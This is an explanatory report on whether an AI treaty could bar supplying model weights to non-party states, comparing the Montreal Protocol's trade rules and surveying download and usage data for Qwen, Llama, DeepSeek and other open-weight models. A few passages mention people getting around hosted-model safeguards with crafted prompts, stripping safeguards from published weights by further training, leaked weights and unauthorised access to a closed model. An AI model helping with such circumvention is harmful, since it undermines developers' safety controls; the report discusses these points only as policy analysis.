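# Open-weight AI releases and treaty limits on supplying models to non-parties

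## What would a treaty keep from outsiders, and what is an open-weight release?

Members of a treaty that controls a dangerous good can agree not to trade that good with states that refuse to join. This makes it harder for outsiders to take over the business the members have given up, and it puts states at a disadvantage for staying out. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains such a rule. A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might likewise forbid its members to supply powerful AI models to states outside it.

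A state that has joined a treaty is called a party, and any other state is a non-party. For AI, a denial would be a rule barring parties and their firms from supplying non-parties with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. But some firms in the states such a treaty would most need already put weights on the internet for anyone to download. Meta, Google and Microsoft have done so in the United States, as have DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A model released this way is an open-weight model, whatever its licence says and whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants use of the model.

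No AI treaty in force bars supply to non-parties, so the question concerns proposals. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty in its field, with 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, but the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not address the supply of models to outsiders. Talks between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have produced less. Their presidents met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported no binding commitment. In November the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in a headline that five years of AI safety talks had brought no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности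 ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026).

The proposals mostly target hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have parties presume against any sale of AI chips to non-parties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would reserve imports of advanced chips for states with certified regulation. Chips are heavy, expensive and countable, whereas weights are files, and what a supplier can do to control them depends on how outsiders obtained them.

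### Three ways to obtain a model

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that determine the output. Developers set them through training, an automated process that uses many examples to adjust the weights step by step until the outputs serve the developer's objective. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training takes expensive computers and months of work, but the finished weights can be copied like any other large file. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's help and train it further for new purposes.

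A foreign user can get access to the model in three ways, but most people know only hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests over the internet, through either a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Because every request runs on the provider's machines, the provider can refuse customers, monitor requests, and close an account, leaving the customer with only the answers already received. Anthropic used its power to refuse customers when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from public release and, according to UN Today, chose around 40 technology firms and some other institutions to receive access.

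However, a provider can refuse a non-party's users only if it knows who they are, and a customer in a party state may pass the service on to them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, points out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that users can also get around a hosted model's safeguards with cleverly built prompts, or weaken them through further training if the provider sells that service. A provider that discovers such customers can still cut off their access.

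In a private transfer, the developer gives the files only to a chosen recipient. The NTIA's example is a group of vetted researchers; another would be a ministry or bank that wants to run the model on its own premises. The supplier can refuse only before delivery. After that, the recipient runs the model on its own machines, and the supplier sees only what the contract entitles it to see. It can demand the files back or order their deletion, and a court may support it, but it cannot be sure that no copy remains. The supplier therefore relies heavily on its choice of recipient and on how well the recipient guards the files.

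Once a developer posts a model's weights on a public site, it loses all three powers, because it cannot choose who downloads them, see what those people do or take the files back. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI instead released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file to one another and no single party controls the distribution. The NTIA adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further and then circulate the altered version. Such changes need far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

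Some control remains over the largest models even after their weights are published. These models run best in commercial data centres, so a legal order to a data-centre company may have some effect, while an order to thousands of private downloaders would have none. Developers can also release a model in stages, giving access to small groups first and watching for problems before widening it. Staged release delays the loss of control but does not limit what happens afterwards, which a treaty would have to accept.

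### What the Montreal Protocol forbids

The Protocol's annexes list the chemicals it controls. Annex A covers the original ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. The parties added more annexes later. Article 4 sets very different rules for different classes of trade with non-parties.

The Montreal Protocol is strictest on the substances themselves. UNEP's *Article 4*, in the version now in force, required each party to ban imports of Annex A substances from non-parties as of 1 January 1990 and exports to them as of 1 January 1993. The parties repeated both bans for each later group of substances. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less damaging group that industry used as a temporary substitute, came under both bans on 1 January 2004.

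The export ban did not start out so broad. UNEP's *Article 4* as signed in 1987 imposed it only on parties operating under Article 5, a category of developing countries with low consumption. Industrial countries faced an accounting penalty instead. The Protocol capped each party's consumption, which it defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports,

with each tonne weighted by how much damage the chemical does to ozone. Article 3, in the 1987 text that UNEP publishes, added that from 1 January 1993 exports to non-parties no longer counted in the subtraction. Take a country that makes 100 weighted tonnes, imports none and ships 20 to a non-party. Its consumption had been 80, and from 1993 it was 100. To stay under the same cap it would have had to make 20 tonnes less or find the saving elsewhere, so every sale to an outsider came out of its own allowance. UNEP's current text keeps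 the rule alongside the general ban.

The treaty treats goods that contain the chemicals differently. UNEP's *Article 1* excludes a substance in a manufactured product from the definition of a controlled substance, unless the product is merely a container for transport or storage. The bans on substances therefore cover a cylinder of refrigerant but not a refrigerator filled with it. The parties agreed to draw up a list of such goods and to ban imports of the listed items from non-parties. The list, UNEP's *Annex D*, covers vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and freezers, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers (intermediate materials for plastics). The parties adopted it in Nairobi in June 1991. FCDO's *Adoption of Annex D* (1993), a paper in the British treaty series, gives 27 May 1992 as the date it took effect. Parties that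 had not objected then had a year to impose the ban.

Article 4 bans parties from importing listed products from non-parties, but it does not ban exporting those products to non-parties. Under this article alone, a manufacturer could ship refrigerators containing a refrigerant to a country where it could not ship the refrigerant itself.

The parties also did not do everything the product clauses provided for. They never wrote the corresponding list for Annex B, which covers further CFCs and two solvents. They reasoned, in a decision recorded by UNEP, that an earlier phase-out date and ratification by an overwhelming majority of countries had left such a list "of little practical consequence". Article 4 also called for them to consider restricting imports of goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as a circuit board washed in a CFC solvent. For Annex A substances,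 they concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that this was "not feasible" at that stage.

The language on technology is weaker. The 1987 text required each party to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing and using the substances. The current paragraph 5 has each party undertake to do so "to the fullest practicable extent", which is stronger but still not a ban. Paragraph 6 is more specific and requires parties to refrain from new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment and know-how that reduce emissions or promote substitutes. None of these paragraphs would have barred a private firm from selling a CFC process to a non-party without government support, though the firm's government could have passed its own law against the sale.

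Article 4 also makes an exception for non-parties that follow the rules. Under paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it complies fully with the control measures, including the trade rules, and if it has submitted data to show this. The 1987 version allowed only imports from such a state, but the current one also allows exports to it. In official guidance from the early 1990s, the Global Atmosphere Division advised that non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to notify their compliance and supply figures if they wanted to avoid the trade controls. New Zealand later wrote the exception into domestic law. Under its *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000*, a certificate from the foreign minister settles whether a country qualifies.

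Under paragraph 9, a state that has accepted the controls on one chemical but not on another counts as a non-party for the second. An AI treaty could likewise treat a state as a party for one class of models and a non-party for another.

### Where weights would fall

The ban on substances suited goods that people use up. Refrigerant leaks, the contents of a spray can disappear into the air, and a country that depends on imports needs another shipment next year. Each shipment can be weighed, and it crosses a border. When the parties adopted their product list, they asked the Secretariat, in UNEP's *Decision III/15*, to find the customs code for every item. Model weights, by contrast, don't wear out with use, and one copy can serve a whole country indefinitely. A download can't be weighed and doesn't pass through customs. The Protocol's arithmetic also fails for models, because a firm that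 sends one abroad still has just as much of it at home.

Hosted access is easier to control than open weights because the provider's machines compute every answer, so the provider can cut off a country by refusing its requests. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on API access for non-parties as a possible further step, but they concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of models whose weights are already public.

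To its user, a set of weights looks more like a refrigerator, a finished product that the owner can run without knowing how it was made. But the Protocol's product clauses would be of little help for withholding models, since they restrict only what parties buy from outsiders. An AI treaty that copied them word for word would leave parties free to sell finished models to any state. Unlike a refrigerator, a model can also be copied as many times as the recipient's storage allows.

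The remaining category, technology, is the closest match for the way weights spread, because know-how multiplies as people share it and a supplier cannot take it back. Paragraph 5 covers technology for both producing and utilizing, and a recipient of weights can likewise train new models from them or run the model as it is. But the Protocol's duty is weakest for technology, which makes it harder to cite as a precedent for restricting weights. That weakness may have mattered less for CFCs. A government that obtained the recipe still had to build a chemical plant, which took money and time, and paragraph 6 barred the parties from putting public money into the project. A government that obtains weights needs computers, which it may already own or be able to rent.

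A firm denial of weights would thus need a clause that the Protocol does not contain, one as binding as its export ban on substances and as broad as its paragraph on technology. The exception for non-parties that comply would also need rethinking. Parties could supply chemicals to a compliant non-party and halt shipments if it later stopped complying, and they could do the same with hosted access to a model. But a state that received weights for complying would keep them even if it later stopped.

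The wording of Article 4 leaves another gap. It refers throughout to exports "to any State not party to this Protocol", which implies that goods have a destination. A private transfer of weights has a destination, but a firm that publishes weights makes them available to every state at once, including parties, without sending them to any particular one. If a treaty simply copied the Protocol's language, governments could disagree in good faith about whether publication was an export at all.

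## Why can one published model undo a denial by every party?

Even if every party fully obeys a denial, and no firm under their control sells or sends weights to anyone in a non-party state, one developer anywhere in the world can defeat the rule by posting a comparable model on a public site. People in non-party states can then copy the weights at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

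The US research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once a model has been trained, its weights can be downloaded or shipped on drives without anyone paying for the training again.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. A year later, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Any government that wanted a copy could have saved one on the first day.

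If a model is already public, a ban on sending it privately to a non-party achieves nothing. A denial therefore withholds from outsiders only the advantage that the best closed model has over the best published one, whoever published it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had an easier job with CFCs, because someone had to make and ship every ton, and few countries had producers. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy, listed seven firms making CFCs and halons in the United States. In 1987, companies reporting to the industry's trade association made about 807,000 metric tons of the two main CFCs, more than three-quarters of it in the United States and the European Community. That total excludes Soviet and Chinese output. The users were too scattered to police, so the negotiators controlled production,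 consumption and trade.

DuPont alone made nearly 25% of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. If a producer of that size had defied the treaty, it could have supplied non-parties with at most a quarter of the world's previous output without building new plants.

For CFCs, then, outsiders' supply is a sum, while for models it is a maximum:

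CFCs available to outsiders = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

best model available to outsiders = max(O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ)

Each Q is the tonnage one producer sells to outsiders, and each O is the quality of the best model one developer has published. If nine of ten equal CFC producers stop selling, outsiders lose 90% of their supply, but if nine of ten developers with equally good models stop publishing, outsiders lose nothing because the tenth developer's model is just as good.

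Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts. But two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied outsiders almost no capability on that measure.

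Any developer can use the same reasoning to justify its next release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, describes judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It cautions that small increases can add up to a large risk. Each release may look harmless compared with the last while the best published model keeps improving. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, the highest published capability never falls. A treaty could withhold only capabilities that developers had not yet published when it took effect.

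### Who can close the gap

A party's own firms are the easiest publishers for a treaty to control. The parties could add a release limit to their denial, barring their firms from publishing the weights of certain models. This limit would have to apply before publication. It would also prevent the parties' own universities and small firms from downloading the weights from a public site, so they would have to get the model by private transfer or hosted access.

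A treaty does not bind firms in states that have not joined. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China stayed out and a Chinese firm published its best model, non-parties would be only roughly seven months behind the best American models, however carefully American firms guarded their weights. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that models are too easily copied and moved across borders for any single jurisdiction to contain them. A treaty covers many jurisdictions, but it has the same problem while one capable publisher stays outside. The parties can try to bring that publisher's government in, or slow its next model by withholding chips, as Scher and colleagues propose.

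A denial might even create such publishers. In January 2025 the US issued a rule that rationed advanced chips among countries, then rescinded it that May. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that states kept a generation behind would have reason to turn to open models, with China as their patron. States shut out by a treaty would have the same reason, and a rival power outside the treaty could win their support by publishing models.

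The parties can require their firms to protect closed weights against theft and leaks, but a thief may be outside every party's jurisdiction. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral AI model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible because a leak doesn't require a break-in. Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to selected researchers when a copy appeared online.

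Outsiders can also use a model without authorisation and without getting its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people had got into the closed model by guessing where it was located. A provider can shut off this kind of access.

The effect of a theft also depends on what the thief does with the weights. An intelligence service that steals them has good reason to keep them secret, in which case only one state gets around the denial. If someone posts the stolen weights online, every state can get them, and the model may be better than anything a developer would have chosen to publish. Security rules can make both outcomes less likely, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some of the remedies, such as securing hardware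 supply chains, would probably take years.

### The decision to join

Published models also affect a government's decision about whether to join the treaty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to frontier models, the most capable in existence, is worth 100 to a state and that the burden of complying with the treaty is 40. Parties get access to frontier models, while non-parties get only published models.

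If there are no open models, a state that joins ends up with 100 − 40 = 60, and a state that stays out has 0. Staying out loses it 100 and saves it 40, so it joins. Now a developer publishes a model worth 70. Joining still yields 60, but staying out yields 70. The state now loses only 30 by staying out, less than the 40 it saves, and it stays out. In general, a state joins if

F − O > C,

where F is the value of frontier access, O the value of the best open model and C the cost of complying.

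With these numbers, the decision changes from joining to staying out when the best open model is worth 60. One release would not keep every state out, because compliance costs differ, and a state that could comply for 20 would still join. States with high compliance costs would stay out, and these may well include states with serious AI industries to restrain, whose membership matters most.

The same calculation shows when a release limit would bring in new members. Suppose a party's firm is about to publish the model worth 70, and the best model from anywhere else is worth 55. If the parties stop the release, the state loses 45 by staying out, so it joins. But if the other model is worth 65, the state loses only 35 and stays out, and the parties have held back their own firm without gaining a member.

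Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a threat to restrict trade must be both credible and severe. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban met both conditions. He writes that the parties never had to impose it, because the threat was enough to change states' behaviour. A threat to withhold AI models may well be credible, but it is not severe if governments can download a good substitute.

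The ban also grew stronger as more states joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the refrigerant market open to non-parties shrank until a tipping point all but forced them to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. For AI models, most accessions would add little to this pressure. Fifty states with no leading developer could join without making the best model available to outsiders any worse. But if the state with the best remaining publisher joined, and the treaty also limited releases, that model could stop improving.

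### What a download does not provide

The figure of 70 does not show the large differences between uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In one test, models had to build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

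The assessors had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the scores suggest. Even so, a government that mainly cares about cyber security might value Kimi K3 at 20 instead of 70. It would then lose 80 by staying out of the treaty, so it would join. Cyber security is also a contest, so a defender with the second-best model is in trouble if its attackers have the best. A government that wants help with translation or paperwork has no such opponent and might value the same model at 95.

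A non-party that downloads a model also has to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a state short of chips would get less than the model's full value. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open models take expertise to serve and adapt.

Membership may bring other benefits, and the parties can lower its cost. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' compliance costs, and rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. In the invented example, a payment of 15 would cut the state's cost of joining from 40 to 25. The state loses 30 by staying out, so it would join even with the open model available.

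Proposals for AI institutions contain other inducements. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on taking part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan by Trager and others under which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. An exporter shut out of certified states' markets would lose sales even if it could download a good model, though this matters little to a country with no AI products to sell.

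Barrett argues that the World Trade Organization attracts members because it offers benefits they can deny to outsiders. Some of the benefits proposed for joining an AI agreement can't be denied in this way. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, lists greater global safety as a reason to join, but a state that stayed out would enjoy most of that safety too. The proposal also offers members a say in the direction of AI, which they can withhold from outsiders. It further offers a share of the project's advances, which it says can go to every member because the information costs little or nothing to pass on. For the same reason, members would find it hard to keep that information among themselves.

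Frontier access is worth less if the supplier may cut it off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and they recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges. In the invented example, a state that expected to lack frontier access a fifth of the time would value the frontier model's advantage over the open model at 24 instead of 30. To compete with open weights, which nobody can take back, the parties would need to guarantee members access that no single government could revoke at short notice.

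## How far have Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek spread?

Most developers who publish weights put them on Hugging Face, and its download counts are the main evidence of how far open-weight models have spread. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these counts to track about 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the biggest developers up to July 2025, and their own program has recorded the totals daily since then. They sort models by the country where the developer has its headquarters, so a download of Alibaba's Qwen in Brazil counts toward the Chinese total.

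### From Llama to Qwen

The European company Mistral AI was the first leader. In December 2023, its models were the basis of 57% of new derivative models, which people make by further training or altering published weights. Meta took the lead with Llama 3, released in April 2024, and by August Llama was the basis of 44% of new derivatives. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories, including future competitors of Meta, began by building on Llama, and that Chinese military researchers used it too.

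In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. The chip maker Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, though it was not the best model for every purpose. Other Chinese firms began publishing far more. According to Hugging Face (2026), the search company Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold.

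By Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. Qwen passed Llama in September, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads (942 million of them for Qwen), American models had 723 million (476 million for Llama) and European models had 163 million. DeepSeek had only 128 million in January 2026, slightly more than Mistral AI.

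Other counts put China ahead by different margins. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American developers. Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41% over the year before March 2026. Lambert and Brand's totals imply a Chinese share of 56% since November 2023. These counts cover different periods and different models. Models from individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site, but Lambert and Brand leave most of them out because they track only the main language models.

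The most recent figures come from a Hugging Face report of August 2026. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article that a Chinese trade body republished, gives the report's totals for the year so far as about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba also announced 3 billion downloads, but the press disagreed about what that figure meant. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Qwen had reached it within six months, whereas China Daily called it the cumulative total across all platforms. China Daily's version fits the other numbers better, because Lambert and Brand had already counted several hundred million Qwen downloads before 2026, and adding the 2.045 billion from 2026 brings the total on Hugging Face alone fairly close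 to 3 billion.

The newer Chinese model families have far fewer downloads. By 23 May 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 11.7 million downloads of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and 7.9 million of a compressed version of GLM-5, from the Beijing company Z.ai. DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million, and one small Qwen model that reads images as well as text had 206.8 million. Early downloads of Kimi K3 have risen quickly. Hugging Face's *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026) recorded about 99,000 on 28 July, and the listing appeared to show 2.45 million by August.

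Raw totals make large models look less popular than they are, because small ones are cheaper to run and programmers load them constantly in automated tests. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size, at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads of the model after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. After 90 days Kimi K2.5 scored 9.55 and GLM-5 scored 7.43, so both were well adopted among the very largest models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the next size class down, still scored 20.31 after 180 days. American open-weight models can evidently still attract users when they are competitive.

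Derivatives have multiplied along with downloads. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Constellation Research quotes the August report's count of 151,448, which is 4.7 times Llama's, and its growth rate of 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, excluding merely repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads, and still find that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen. Llama's share had fallen to 11%.

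### What a download count leaves out

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests certain files from a model. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts only these files so that a model split into many parts is not counted many times. But the count includes automated requests and repeat requests from the same user.

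Download counts can overstate or understate how widely a model is used, and nobody knows the net error. A software firm whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day would add 18,250 downloads a year, all for one user. A ministry that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand computers would add only one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems. They also point out that cloud companies keep their own copies and that some users go to other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

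Data on use can serve as a check on download counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Lambert and Brand conclude that use and downloads follow the same trends, and they clearly do for China's overall rise.

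For a single model family, downloads and use can differ widely. Llama's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet Llama gained another 152 million downloads between September and the following March. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a comparable number of downloads. OpenRouter's figures are incomplete too, because they include only the ten most used open-weight models each month and leave out models that firms run on their own machines. Still, Llama's downloads alone probably overstate its current importance.

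For a treaty, the more serious gap is that the published totals, which run to billions of downloads, don't show how many went to countries likely to stay outside it. They show only where the models come from. Hugging Face says that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, so a good part of Qwen's total may come from Chinese developers. Some of the remaining downloads come from the United States and its allies, which a treaty might well include.

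### Models in scientific papers

Scientific papers offer a better view of use, because authors state which models they used and where they work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million full-text articles from a collection downloaded in July 2026. A program first searched for names from a checked list of models. Many of these names have other meanings, such as "llama" for the animal, so a small language model trained on scientific text used the surrounding words to classify whether an ambiguous name referred to the AI model. A second classifier of the same type separated papers whose authors had used the model from those that only mentioned it.

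To train the classifiers, Dunivin had a DeepSeek model label 1,500 passages for each task, after checking its labels against a small set of human ones. The classifier for use agreed with DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. A third classifier removed disclosures that AI helped write the paper, since these aren't about the research itself. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from papers that use several. A researcher comparing models will include as many as possible, while one who uses a single family has had to choose. The shares for the first half of 2026 were:

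| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

In 2023, GPT models appeared in 80.9% of the papers that used a single model family. Llama's share of such papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and has since declined. Kimi's share is tiny, partly because papers take time to publish, and Dunivin expects it to grow.

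Dunivin had usable information on authors' institutions for 48,129 of the papers that used one model family. After adjusting for date and field of research, the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high when the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution as when the paper had no visible link to China. The odds are the share of papers that used an open-weight model divided by the share that did not.

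Nearly all of the difference came from Chinese models. After similar adjustments, 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions in 2026 used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight families, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Researchers in China therefore favored Qwen and DeepSeek in particular, rather than open-weight models in general. Chinese models have also spread well beyond China, though most researchers elsewhere still use other models. Among papers with no visible link to China, the share using a Chinese family rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026.

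These estimates are weak where they matter most, because only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen had information on where their authors worked. If the rest come disproportionately from China, the true divide is wider, but if they come mostly from elsewhere, Qwen has spread further than the estimate suggests.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict Dunivin's study. It reports that researchers in China and the United States engage with Chinese open-weight models at broadly similar rates. The results may differ partly because its comparison of company researchers, at least, is based on references to models, and authors refer to many models they never run. Dunivin's non-Chinese group also includes countries other than the United States. Dunivin's study is the better guide to who depends on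 these models because it separates use from mention.

Jin and colleagues also searched US patents, which often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies do write about the Chinese models in papers, so Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use these models but prefer not to say so in a legal document. That is plausible, but the patents would look the same if company lawyers had kept Chinese models out of commercial products.

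### Governments and sanctioned states

Singapore is the clearest case of a government building on foreign weights. Its SEA-LION project adapts existing models to the languages of Southeast Asia. Tan (2025) described it in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* as one of two national language models in a 70 million Singapore dollar programme. In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the newest version used Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion weights. The model had been trained further on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

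The headline overstated the break with Meta. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions based on Llama and Google's Gemma as well as Qwen. But Singapore has kept using Qwen: AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which has funding from the National Research Foundation, is built on the later Qwen3.6-27B.

Singapore can buy American closed models, so its choice suggests that a mid-sized open-weight model is good enough for work in regional languages. Alibaba's cloud division also gave Singapore technical support for the training, and a treaty could forbid that kind of service even if it could not prevent the download. Rio de Janeiro has a Qwen-based model too. South Korea has instead picked five domestic firms and laboratories to produce their own competitive models, according to Hugging Face.

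Evidence on Africa and on states under sanctions mostly concerns DeepSeek's chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives shares of about 25% for Iran and 23% for Syria. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe. According to Microsoft, it was higher elsewhere because American services are restricted or hard to reach in several of those countries, and because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card.

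These percentages don't measure open-weight use alone, because Microsoft did not separate people who use DeepSeek's own website or app from those who use a copy of the model running elsewhere. ClickOrlando notes that the chatbot was often popular where it came preinstalled on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. That app relies on hosted access, so much of this use in Cuba or Ethiopia could stop within a day if China joined a treaty that covered hosted access.

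A large share of a small market can also mean few users, and ClickOrlando describes AI adoption in Belarus and Cuba as low. But adoption is growing in several sanctioned countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft bases these figures on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country, and does not break down the growth by model. The figures suggest that restrictions on American services have not kept AI out of these countries.

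The best evidence on open weights themselves comes from Russia. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), drawing on Kommersant, gives figures from Yandex AI Studio, a Russian cloud platform for businesses. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7.5%. The platform's head said use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year.

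These figures come from one company, but they describe work for paying customers in Russia, which is under heavy sanctions. They also show that an American model, gpt-oss, is in use there. Because its weights are public, a Russian provider can offer it without an OpenAI account.

### Small models and frontier capability

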